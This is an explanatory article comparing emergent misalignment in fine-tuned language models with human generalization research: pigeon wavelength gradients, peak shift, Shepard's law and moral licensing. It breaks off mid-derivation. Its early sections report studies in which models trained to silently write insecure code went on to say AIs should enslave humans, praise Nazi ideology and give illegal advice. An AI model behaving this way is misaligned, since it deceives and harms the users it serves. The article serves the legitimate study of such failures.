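# Stimulus generalization, halo effects and moral spillover as human analogues of value spread in trained networks

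## Value spillover and the human patterns it is compared with

Training a neural network to behave differently in one narrow area often changes its behaviour in other areas too. Spillover is a change in behaviour or judgement that the training, or some other manipulation, did not target. Most of the research concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and the cases that worry people involve bad conduct that spreads from a few thousand training examples into ordinary conversation. Psychologists have long studied patterns in people and animals that look much the same, but it is not at all obvious that their findings can predict how networks will behave.

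### Fine-tuning and activations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set them by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example usually pairs a user's request with the answer the trainer wants, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model gives answers of that sort. Nobody picks by hand which weights change. The same weights also produce the model's answers on every other subject, so fine-tuning for one purpose can also affect those answers.

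Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a particular input, so unlike the weights, they differ with every question. Researchers can record the activations for two questions, treat each record as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and measure the distance between the points. A short distance means that the network treats the two inputs alike, whether or not a human reader would. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average point of the prompts in a set of fine-tuning examples.

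### The insecure-code experiment

Most later work starts from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues released a first preprint on it in February 2025 and gave a fuller account in *Nature* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). "Emergent" is used here as in research on language models, where it describes behaviours that appear only in models of sufficient size or ability.

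"Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help with a program and the assistant replies with code alone, which contains a security hole. For instance, one answer copies a file as requested, then sets its permissions so that anyone on the machine can alter it. The user never asks for the flaw, and the assistant never mentions it. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back for testing.

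The fine-tuned model was then asked eight questions unrelated to code, including what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, how to make a quick buck, and what to do about boredom. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge filtered out answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned model claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave plainly illegal advice. Answers of this kind made up 20% of its total, compared with 0% for the original model.

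The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1 and near zero in weaker models. But when Betley and colleagues reworded the eight questions to require answers as Python strings, the rate rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed aligned under the original wording.

These percentages depend on how they are measured. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee complained that the test set was small and that on 48 further questions, fixed in advance, every model but GPT-4o showed rates of about 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-4o on those questions too, and that the exact figure mattered little because they wanted to show that the effect exists. That is a fair defence of their claim, but it is less help to anyone who wants to predict the figure. *Not All Misalignment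 Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual rates are sensitive to the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. Across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, it also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. The data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small set of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that rapid improvement disappeared when the experimenters evened out the lengths of the responses.

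### The teaching control

Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models. Models fine-tuned on secure code answered the eight questions normally. "Jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models, by contrast, typically kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones.

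The most informative comparison kept the assistant's insecure code identical to that in the main experiment and changed only the user's request. The user now explicitly asked for code with vulnerabilities, for a legitimate reason such as teaching a security class. With this change, the broad effect largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning matters, not just the content of its answers.

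That reading relies on a human idea, and the referees disagreed about it. One found the result striking and suggested that, intuitively, fine-tuning infers the motive that would have led to an output and then strengthens it. Another, in the same *Peer Review File*, called the talk of perceived deception unjustified. The teaching prompts might simply supply strong, benign cues that override the spread, without any inferred motive. In reply, the researchers pointed to later studies in which training on bad medical or legal advice had the same broad effect, and to internal features that resemble a "toxic persona" (a persona is the character a language model takes on in its answers). Those studies make it more likely that something like a nasty character is involved, but they don't test what the teaching prompts do.

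Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the teaching control and again got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then framed each question to resemble the training prompts, adding a line about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. With this framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time, so the result does not hold for every model. The GPT-4.1 result counts against the idea that a good reason for a request simply stops a model from learning misaligned behaviour, because the misaligned answers appeared when the questions were framed as legitimate classroom requests.

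Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation that does not involve motives. They put an instruction asking for the bad trait before every training example, removed it at test time, and found that the trait spread much less. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. On this view, a request for flawed code for a class works the same way. Some prompts still drew broad misbehaviour out of models trained this way, and Tan and colleagues saw similar patterns in models from the teaching control. They say they do not fully understand these results.

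### Three human patterns

An animal or person that has learned a response to one stimulus will also give it to similar stimuli. The response usually weakens as the stimuli become less similar, and psychologists plot this decline as a curve called the generalization gradient.

The halo effect belongs to judgement. A rater's general impression of somebody, or one salient quality, pulls the ratings of separate qualities towards it.

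Moral licensing means behaving less well after a good act than one would have without it. Moral consistency is the opposite tendency, to behave in line with the earlier act, whether it was good or bad.

All of these have an obvious counterpart in the insecure-code result, and people already make the human comparison informally. In an online discussion of why narrow training makes models broadly bad, one participant compared the model to a ten-year-old who has often watched a parent punch a doctor. He expected the child to learn to hit people in general, rather than to punch doctors and be polite to police officers. Another participant used a similar example to make the opposite point. He thought the link between bad medical advice and bad political opinions in the model needed explaining, because he would not expect teaching a child to punch doctors to also make it kick cats and trample flowers.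 Someone replied that a child trained that way would kick cats.

One comparison therefore served both to explain the spread and to show how odd it is. This is a problem because everyone in the discussion already knew the result. Moral licensing and moral consistency make the problem worse because together they fit any outcome. If a model behaves worse after training on good deeds, that looks like licensing, and if it behaves better, that looks like consistency.

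### When an analogy predicts

Scientific analogies vary greatly in how strongly they support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* places hydrodynamic models at the strong end. Engineers can measure water moving through a system of pipes and infer the stresses in a planned structure, because the same equations govern both. Near the weak end is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. His argument gave readers a reason to take the idea seriously, but little more.

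In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse described an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the familiar domain and one for the domain in question. Its rows are sorted using terms John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is made up of facts about the familiar domain that may or may not hold in the other. Only the neutral analogy can give a prediction, since the other rows list what people already know. A short version of the table for spillover might look like this.

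| | Person or animal | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | A response learned in one setting turns up in others | Training on insecure code changes answers to questions unrelated to code |
| Negative analogy | Remembers an earlier act as its own | Meets each new question with changed weights and no training examples in view |
| Neutral analogy, until somebody runs the test | A good act sometimes leads to worse conduct afterwards | Training on good acts may or may not do the same |

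Hesse set three conditions for a sound argument from analogy. The two domains must share observable properties, causal relations must link the known similarities to the predicted feature, and no known difference may involve properties or causes that are essential in the familiar domain. The human patterns easily meet the first condition, but the causal requirements are harder to meet. If licensing in people depends on remembering one's own good deed, the difference in the second row of the table may be essential, and the prediction in the third row would lose its support.

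Her causal requirement is probably too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and from these he predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, but he made the prediction before anyone had checked it and asked for the experiment. An analogy between people and networks could likewise be useful without a shared mechanism, if it makes predictions that can be tested.

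To be useful, the comparison with a child who watches a parent would have to predict the direction and size of the spillover, and which behaviours change. It gets the direction right, since bad training leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Size is harder to predict, because nothing about children would lead anyone to expect spillover of 20% in one model, 50% in its successor and almost nothing in a weaker one. The comparison may also mislead about which behaviours change. One would expect a person who had turned generally bad to go along with bad requests too, but the insecure-code models typically refused them.

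A prediction must also beat a simple baseline, a forecast that anyone could make without the theory. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, supply two good ones. They fine-tuned models to raise one propensity at a time (a measurable tendency, such as flattery or power-seeking) and measured what happened to the others. For the first baseline, which takes no training, they used a standing instruction at the start of the conversation to tell the model to show the target trait, and noted what else changed. For the second, they described the experiment to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and asked it to guess the results without giving it any theory. The instruction scored 0.58 and the unaided guesses about 0.34 to 0.35.

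Those scores are rank correlations, also called Spearman's rho, which measure how well one ordering matches another on a scale from -1 to 1. Take an invented case. Somebody plans to fine-tune a model to flatter its users and forecasts which of five other traits will rise most: agreeableness first, then dishonesty, self-promotion, risk-taking and spite. Measurement puts dishonesty first, agreeableness second, self-promotion third, spite fourth and risk-taking fifth. Four traits are one place off and one is exactly right. With $d$ for the gap between a trait's two ranks and $n$ for the number of traits, and no ties,

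$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

A forecast that exactly reverses the measured order would score -1 and a worthless one would score near 0, so a negative score can be informative. Li and colleagues first grouped questions into bins of up to twenty, which smooths out noise. They report an average score of -0.73 between a question's distance from the training prompts and the harm in the fine-tuned model's answer, so answers to questions farther away tended to be less harmful. The same calculation on the models before fine-tuning gave about -0.07.

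Rho depends only on rank order. A forecast that five traits will rise by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points gets a rho of 1 if they in fact rise by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. It also gets a 1 if all five fall, as long as traits with higher forecasts fall less. A high rank correlation is therefore evidence that the forecast ranked the changes correctly, but their direction and size need separate checks.

### Judgement, context and training

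Experimenters who study spillover in networks manipulate different things, and it is easy to mistakenly cite a result about one kind of manipulation as support for a claim about another.

Spillover within one judgement occurs when a model or a person rates several qualities of the same thing and one quality pulls the other ratings in its direction. It requires no learning. An experimenter can test for it by changing that quality and holding the others constant. The halo effect is the natural human comparison.

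Spillover from context arises when something earlier in the conversation, such as an instruction, a few examples or a record of the model's own actions, shifts its later behaviour. The weights don't change, so the shift doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Among the human patterns, licensing and consistency look most like this, since they depend on what a person has just done. Stimulus generalization is closest to spillover from training, as in the insecure-code experiment, where the weights have changed and the shift can appear in any later conversation.

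Prompting and fine-tuning can have different effects. One of the *Nature* referees noted that Betley and colleagues saw no broad effect when the insecure code appeared only as examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues compared the spillover from eight examples in the prompt with the spillover from fine-tuning on the same trait. The two sets of shifts matched fairly well in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without assistant training (rank correlation 0.67), but much less well in the instruction-tuned version (0.16). Li and colleagues found that the effect declined with distance in fine-tuned models but not in models prompted into an evil persona.

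Some findings depend on both the training data and the framing of the question. The 7.1% that Dubiński and colleagues measured appeared only when a model had been trained on the teaching data and was then asked a question framed like it. It did not appear when that model was asked plain questions, or when a model trained on secure code was asked the framed ones.

Someone who does a good deed remembers it and may also learn from it, and an experiment on moral licensing cannot easily separate the two effects. With a network, an experimenter can isolate learning by fine-tuning the model and testing it in a fresh conversation, or isolate memory by describing the deed in the prompt without changing the weights.

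## How learned responses spread to similar stimuli in animals and people

Stimulus generalization has been measured more exactly than the other two human patterns, and many of the best measurements come from pigeons. In the usual experiment, a hungry bird first earns food by responding to one stimulus. The experimenter then presents other stimuli that were never paired with food and counts the bird's responses to each.

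Associative theories of learning hold that each stimulus activates a set of elements inside the animal, and that a reward strengthens the link between the response and whichever elements are active at that moment. A new stimulus that activates some of the same elements therefore produces some of the response. In *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2017) used grids of 36 small icons as stimuli, so the overlap could be counted. Stimuli two steps apart on their scale shared two thirds of their icons. On the simplest version of the theory, a response learned to one would appear to the other at about two thirds of its strength. The learner need not notice the resemblance or reason from it, because the response is linked to elements that several stimuli share, much as a language model uses the same weights to answer every question.

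### Gradients in pigeons and other animals

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish reported the classic case in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956). They trained four groups of pigeons to peck a small disc lit from behind by a single wavelength of light, which was 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (nm), from green to orange, depending on the group. Pecks produced food on a variable-interval schedule, meaning only after an unpredictable wait. Birds trained this way peck steadily and continue long after the food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore stop the food, show each bird eleven wavelengths repeatedly in random order, and obtain a full curve of its responses across wavelengths.

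Each group pecked most at its own training wavelength, and the rate fell to very little about 40 nm to either side. *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), the pair's account for general readers in *Scientific American*, describes the rate as declining in proportion to the difference in wavelength, which would give a straight line on each side. The actual curves look more like a bell.

Guttman and Kalish found that generalization curves were about equally wide across the spectrum, although they had expected wider curves where pigeons are bad at telling wavelengths apart. So a pigeon that pecks at 560 nm after training at 550 nm is not simply mistaking one light for the other.

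Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found that the form of the curve hardly depends on the species, the sense involved, whether the animal is feeding or finding its way, or whether it learned the response or inherited it. The steepness does vary. According to *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, a steeper slope means that the animal discriminates better between the stimuli, and a flat one means that it responds to them alike.

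The extinction of a learned response also generalizes by degrees. In the experiments of *Generalization Gradients for Acquisition and Extinction in Human Contingency Learning*, people in five groups learned to respond to one stimulus and then encountered a second, whose similarity to the first differed by group. How strongly the response carried over depended on that similarity. The experimenters then extinguished the response to the second stimulus in every group and presented the first one again. The original response recovered to different degrees across the groups, so a correction made on one case also carries over unevenly to similar ones.

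The bell-shaped curve has one large exception. When stimuli differ in intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the loudness of a sound, Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses often keep getting stronger as intensity increases past that of the familiar stimulus. Something similar happens with size. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of one length approached a longer panel more readily than a shorter one, and they responded more strongly to a panel twice the original length than to the original. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, argues that such data are hard to reconcile with the idea that generalization depends on the distance between stimuli. On that account, no stimulus should draw a stronger response than the trained one, since none can be closer to it.

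### Experience of differences

In *The Pavlovian Theory of Generalization* (1946), published ten years before the pigeon curves, Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected the idea that rewarding a response to one stimulus automatically creates a graded tendency to respond to similar stimuli. They argued that a bird that earns food under a green light learns to respond to some feature it noticed, perhaps only that a light is on. Wavelength becomes a scale for the bird only after it has compared colours and found that the difference matters. On this view, a sloping curve in a later test reflects comparisons the animal made earlier in its life or during the test.

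Lashley and Wade's account predicts that animals with no experience of colour differences will have flat generalization curves. Ordinary pigeons have seen too many colours to test this, so Neil Peterson (1962) raised ducklings under the nearly pure yellow light of a sodium lamp, trained them to peck at that colour and tested them with others. Their curves were flat. But Riley and Leuin (1971) raised chickens in light of one wavelength and still found a slope, so a lifetime without colour differences does not reliably flatten the gradient.

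Jenkins and Harrison (1960) produced better evidence for a weaker form of the claim. They trained pigeons to peck a lit disc for food. For one group, a 1,000-hertz tone was always on during training. When these birds later heard tones between 300 and 3,500 hertz, or no tone at all, they pecked at about the same rate throughout. A second group had discrimination training, in which pecks could earn food when the tone was on but not when it was off. These birds pecked most at 1,000 hertz, and their rate dropped sharply at higher and lower frequencies.

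Nobody had taught the second group that 1,000 hertz differs from 1,500. They had learned only that the tone mattered, but their responses formed a gradient along pitch. In a follow-up two years later, Jenkins and Harrison withheld food during a tone of 950 hertz instead of during silence, and the gradient became narrower still.

The flat curve reappears when experimenters repeat the procedure, but it depends on the light behind the disc, which seems to overshadow the tone, so that the bird learns little about the tone because the light is more useful to it. Lashley and Wade were right that rewarding a response in the presence of a stimulus does not guarantee a gradient along every scale on which that stimulus can be measured, but they were probably wrong that the animal must learn each scale from scratch. A language model has already encountered an enormous number of differences in its training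 text before fine-tuning, so their objection gives little reason to expect flat curves in fine-tuned models.

### Excitation, inhibition and the peak shift

Training an animal to discriminate between two similar stimuli on one scale can lead it to prefer a third that it was not trained on, an effect Kenneth Spence derived theoretically in 1937. He spent four years at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology in Florida, where he did his seminal work on discrimination learning in chimpanzees, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024). Spence was trying to explain transposition, in which an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares will often choose a still larger square over the one it was trained to choose. Wolfgang Köhler and the other Gestalt psychologists concluded that the animal had learned a relation, "larger than".

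Spence thought that two opposing gradients could explain how animals learn to discriminate between stimuli. In his account, each reward builds up excitation, a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Each unrewarded response builds up inhibition, a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response to any stimulus on the scale depends on its excitation minus its inhibition. *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems* (Spence, 1938) described learning as a cumulative process, complete when the difference in strength between the two stimuli is big enough to outweigh every irrelevant difference, such as a liking for one of the food boxes. This account does not involve insight, and Spence complained that the Gestalt school had never explained how insight would produce the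 learning.

Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does. Suppose that food follows pecks at 550 nm and never follows pecks at 560. Let excitation be a bell curve (a Gaussian) of height 1 centred on 550, inhibition a bell curve of height 0.6 centred on 560, and let both have a width, in the sense of a standard deviation, of 15 nm. The net response at wavelength $x$ is

$$R(x) = e^{-(x-550)^2/(2 \times 15^2)} - 0.6\,e^{-(x-560)^2/(2 \times 15^2)}.$$

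| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The strongest response is near 544 nanometres, even though only light at 550 ever brought food. Psychologists call this shift away from the unrewarded light the peak shift. Moving a few nanometres down from 550 barely reduces excitation, because the excitation curve is nearly flat at its peak, but it reduces inhibition a good deal, because the inhibition curve is steep at 550.

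The table also accounts for transposition. An animal that responds according to these values will choose 540 nm over 550 nm, which looks like a preference for the shorter wavelength. But it will also choose 540 nm over 530 nm, whereas an animal that had learned to choose the shorter wavelength would pick 530 nm.

Spence had no curves of this kind from real animals, but H. M. Hanson obtained them in 1959 from pigeons, using Guttman and Kalish's method. He rewarded pecks at a 550 nm light with food and gave each of four groups a different unrewarded light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm. He then tested the birds on 13 wavelengths without food. *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970) reports that all but three of the 24 birds showed a peak shift. The curves were also steeper on the side of the unrewarded light, as Spence's model predicted.

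The model predicted other results less well. It implied that the shift should grow as the unrewarded light came closer to the rewarded one, and Hanson believed his data showed this. But Gray found that the group averages all peaked at 540 nm. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which gives a shift of about 6 nm for an unrewarded light of 560 nm, 4 nm for 570 nm and less than 1 nm for 590 nm, where the two bell curves barely overlap. The model also got the height of the peak wrong. Subtraction can only lower a curve, and in the table the peak drops from 1 to 0.58, but Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than birds without discrimination training did at 550 nm.

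There is better support for the idea that inhibition causes the shift. Herbert Terrace, in work that Gray reviews, taught pigeons the discrimination with hardly any errors by introducing the unrewarded light for two seconds at a time and gradually lengthening it. With so few unrewarded pecks there should be little inhibition, and there was no peak shift. Other experimenters arranged the food so that pigeons pecked at the same rate at both lights, even though one brought more food, and the shift again disappeared. But the shift also fades with practice. All four of Terrace's birds showed it after 30 training sessions, two after 45 and one after 60.

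Gray's own experiment used tilted lines. Three groups of five pigeons learned to peck at a vertical line and ignore one tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, but none of the birds showed a peak shift. Three earlier attempts by Gray and others had also failed, although two published studies had found the effect with line tilt. Gray pointed out that journals seldom print negative results, so it is hard to know how often experimenters have looked for a peak shift and not found one. The effect is well established for colour in pigeons, and Ghirlanda and Enquist's later review treats it as a predictable result whenever rewarded and unrewarded stimuli lie close together. Predicting it for a stimulus dimension that nobody has tested calls for more caution.

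### Rules in human learners

People don't always generalize the way animals do. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, who spent years comparing them, remarked that "people are not so easily persuaded to behave like pigeons, rabbits, or rats". When people learn a simple discrimination, such as pressing one key for a dimmer light and another for a brighter one, they often work out the rule. Their accuracy then climbs and stays high out to the extremes of brightness, with no peak. Pigeons given an equivalent two-key task still produce a peak, according to Livesey and McLaren. In some human experiments on brightness, the range of lights in the test influenced responses far more than anything the subjects had learned about particular lights.

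People show the same pattern as animals when the scale is hard to put into words. Wills and Mackintosh (1998) tested this with grids of abstract icons, ordered along an artificial scale on which each step swapped a few icons for others. The scale had no obvious "more" or "less", and both people and pigeons showed a peak shift. However, when the icons kept fixed positions from trial to trial instead of being shuffled, pigeons responded most to the grid they had learned, and their response to neighbouring grids fell quickly.

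Livesey and McLaren (2009) observed people who began a test by generalizing on physical similarity, then switched to a rule they could state once the test stimuli had revealed it. People can therefore generalize in two ways, which lead to different predictions for stimuli far from the trained ones. If they rely on similarity, the response should fade with distance, but if they rely on a rule such as "the brighter one", it should hold at any distance. The response would presumably also hold at any distance in a fine-tuned model that had learned something like "give harmful answers".

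### Shepard's law

Generalization gradients for colour, pitch and tilt differ in width and sometimes in shape, and measuring the stimuli more accurately does not remove these differences. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, pointed out that generalization can even increase with physical difference. Animals and people respond more alike to tones an octave apart than to tones somewhat closer together, and red and violet look related although they lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Shepard concluded that the relevant distance is psychological, meaning the distance between two stimuli in a space that represents how the learner perceives them.

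To find that space he used multidimensional scaling, a method he had helped to invent. It takes the measured generalization between every pair of stimuli and places the stimuli as points on a map, so that pairs with more generalization lie closer together. The method uses only the order of the measurements and assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. When Shepard then plotted generalization against distance on the map, for a dozen sets of data from people and pigeons, each set fell close to an exponential decay,

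$$g(d) = e^{-\lambda d},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\lambda$ sets the steepness. Equal steps reduce the response by equal proportions: if it falls to a half at one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter at two and an eighth at three.

He also offered a reason why any sensible learner should show such a curve. Suppose an animal eats a berry and falls ill. The berries that have this effect occupy some region of the animal's psychological space. The animal knows one point in that region but not the region's size or boundaries, and it has to estimate the chance that a second berry, at distance $d$ from the first, also lies inside.

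In one dimension the region is an interval of some length $s$. If the interval contains the first berry, and every position that does so is equally likely, then it contains the second with probability $1 - d/s$ when $s$ is greater than $d$, and otherwise not at all. The animal must average this over all the sizes it considers possible. With $p(s)$ for its beliefs about size,

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) ds.$$

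If $p(s) = \lambda^2 s e^{-\lambda s}$, which makes very small and very large regions both unlikely, the integral is exactly $e^{-\lambda d}$. Shepard found that other reasonable beliefs about size give nearly the same curve. The curved shape comes from the animal's uncertainty about the region's size. If the animal knew the size, the gradient would fall to zero in a straight line.

Ghirlanda and Enquist dispute the exponential shape. Leaving aside intensity scales, they found that Gaussian curves fit the data they reviewed better. The two curves differ mostly near the peak, where a Gaussian is rounded and an exponential comes to a point. Part of the disagreement may come from how distance is measured, since a curve plotted against wavelength need not have the same shape as one plotted against psychological distance. Confusion between very similar stimuli would also round off the point. The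 disagreement matters little for a forecast scored by rank correlation, because both curves fall steadily with distance and so rank the stimuli identically.

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's argument in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). They treated it as a case of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and reweights them as evidence arrives. This allowed the hypotheses to be any sets, such as "even numbers" or "mammals", not just regions of a space, and allowed the learner to have several examples instead of one.

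Several examples change the gradient because of what Tenenbaum and Griffiths call the size principle. If somebody draws examples from the true set, a small set that contains them all makes those examples more probable than a large set does. With $n$ independent examples, a hypothesis of size $s$ gets a weight proportional to $1/s^n$, so large hypotheses lose ground quickly. Tenenbaum had already derived the result for intervals, on the assumption that no scale is favoured beforehand. When the examples span a range $r$, the probability of extending the response to a point at distance $d$ beyond that range is

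$$\frac{1}{(1 + d/r)^{\,n-1}}.$$

If a learner's examples span 10 units and a new case lies 5 units outside that range, the probability that the new case belongs to the same set is 0.67 after two examples and 0.30 after four. A learner who has seen many examples in a tight cluster should therefore conclude that the cluster is the whole set.

The size principle makes the insecure-code result look odder, because 6,000 examples, all of them flawed programs, should teach a learner that the lesson is about programs. But the principle assumes that the learner treats its examples as draws from the set to be learned, and fine-tuning need not work that way. Tenenbaum and Griffiths also allow for strong prior beliefs, so a learner that initially found "malicious in general" far more plausible than "malicious only in code" could keep the broad hypothesis for a long time.

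### Fear and concepts

Learned responses can spread between stimuli that are similar only in meaning. Gregory Razran showed this in 1939 by conditioning people to salivate at printed words, which he displayed while they ate. He then tested words that sounded like the originals and words with similar meanings. People who had learned to salivate at "urn" salivated more at "vase" than at "earn".

Modern experiments use mild electric shocks in place of food. Joseph Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy reviewed them in *Categories, Concepts, and Conditioning* (2015). In one study, Dunsmoor, Alex Martin and Kevin LaBar (2012) showed people pictures of animals and tools. Some people received a shock with half the animal pictures, and others with half the tool pictures. Every picture showed a different thing and none was repeated, so people could not learn to treat any single picture as a warning. They still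 sweated more, and expected a shock more, when they saw a new picture from the category that had been paired with shocks. The pictures in each category had little visually in common beyond showing animals or tools.

How far a learned response spreads within a category depends partly on how typical the original example was. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014) found that fear spread better from typical members of a category to unusual ones than the other way around. Research on reasoning had already found the same asymmetry. People who are told that robins have some property readily infer that penguins have it too, but they are less sure that robins share a property of penguins.

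This asymmetry is a problem for any account based only on distance, because the distance from a robin to a penguin equals the distance back. Accounts in which learners form hypotheses about sets explain it better. A robin brings to mind "birds", while a penguin might bring to mind "birds", "flightless birds" or "animals of the far south", so learners have more ways to confine a lesson about penguins to a narrow set. If networks generalize in the same way, bad behaviour trained in an ordinary case should spread further than bad behaviour trained in a peculiar one, a difference that no single distance between two topics can capture.

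### Likes and dislikes

Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook (2004) applied the same framework to attitudes in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, using a computer game called BeanFest in which players must eat beans to survive. The beans vary in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles, from one to ten. Each scale has ten steps, giving a 10-by-10 grid of 100 possible beans. Fazio and colleagues chose 36 of them from six regions of the grid, half good and half bad. Eating a good bean adds 10 points of energy, and eating a bad one takes away 10. On each turn, the player sees a bean and decides whether to eat it. In the basic version, a player who declines never finds out what the bean would have done.

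The players then judged all 100 beans, including 64 they had not seen before. Their attitudes generalized as the pigeons' pecking did, so they tended to judge new beans as good when they resembled known good ones and bad when they resembled known bad ones. But they called more of the new beans bad than they would have if good and bad attitudes had spread equally, as if they gave more weight to resemblance to a harmful bean than to equal resemblance to a useful one.

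Players also remembered the bad beans better than the good ones, and this difference has a simpler explanation. A player who mistakes a bad bean for a good one will eat it and discover the error, while a player who mistakes a good bean for a bad one will avoid it and go on believing it is bad. When the game revealed each bean's value whether or not the player ate it, the difference in learning disappeared. Negative attitudes still spread further to new beans, so better memory for bad beans cannot fully explain the wider spread.

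In BeanFest an attitude spreads from one object to similar ones, whereas in the halo effect it spreads between separate qualities of one object. If networks generalize as BeanFest players did, training on bad examples should spill over further than equally strong training on good ones. But a player with limited energy has good reason to fear an uncertain bean more than want it, and fine-tuning involves no such stakes. If the human bias comes from the consequences of mistakes, the BeanFest result gives no reason to expect the same bias in networks, though they might show it for some other reason.

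### Similarity measured in advance

The claim that responses spread to similar stimuli is a prediction only if we can say which stimuli are similar before seeing where the response spreads. Otherwise it is circular. If fear of a dog spreads to wolves and not to cats, we can say afterwards that wolves are more like dogs, but we could have found an equally plausible explanation if it had spread to cats and not to wolves.

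Measuring the physical difference between stimuli avoids the circularity of inferring similarity from the responses it is meant to explain. This works well for pigeons and colours, but not for tones an octave apart, which can be treated as similar despite their different frequencies. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* instead represents each stimulus by the pattern of activation it causes in the receptors of the sense organs, which a physiologist can work out without observing the animal's responses. But receptors do not register that a hammer and a saw are both tools, so this method could not have predicted how fear spreads within a category.

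Shepard's maps capture what the learner perceives, but he built them from the responses he wanted to explain. The maps could still have failed to fit the data, because ten stimuli make 45 pairs and a flat map has only 20 coordinates to adjust. However, a map made from ten stimuli doesn't show where an eleventh belongs. To predict its position, an experimenter needs another kind of measurement, such as similarity ratings from people who took no part in the conditioning, or how often people confuse the stimuli when they have to tell them apart quickly.

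The other quantities also need to be fixed by experiment, ideally one that does not involve the spread under test. In the worked example of the peak shift, the height of the inhibition, 0.6, was chosen rather than measured. If it were half as high, the peak would move less than 3 nm from the rewarded light instead of 6 nm. The steepness $\lambda$ in Shepard's law and the extra weight on bad beans also have no fixed values until they are measured.

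Similarity between stimuli is easier to measure in a network than in a pigeon, because an experimenter can compute the distances between the network's activations before fine-tuning begins.

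## Whether spillover in trained networks falls off with distance

The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect spillover in a network to weaken with distance. The distance that should matter under that arithmetic differs slightly from the one researchers have measured so far.

### One training step

Suppose a network gives a single number $f(x)$ for an input $x$, and the trainer wants it to give $y$. For each weight, the training procedure works out how much a small increase in that weight would raise $f(x)$. The list of these sensitivities, one per weight, is the parameter gradient, $\nabla f(x)$. (It is unrelated to the generalization gradient.) If the procedure aims to reduce half the squared error, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

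$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(y - f(x))\,\nabla f(x).$$

The same weights also produce the output for any other input $x'$. When the step is small, that output changes by

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \nabla f(x') \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,(y - f(x))\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x').$$

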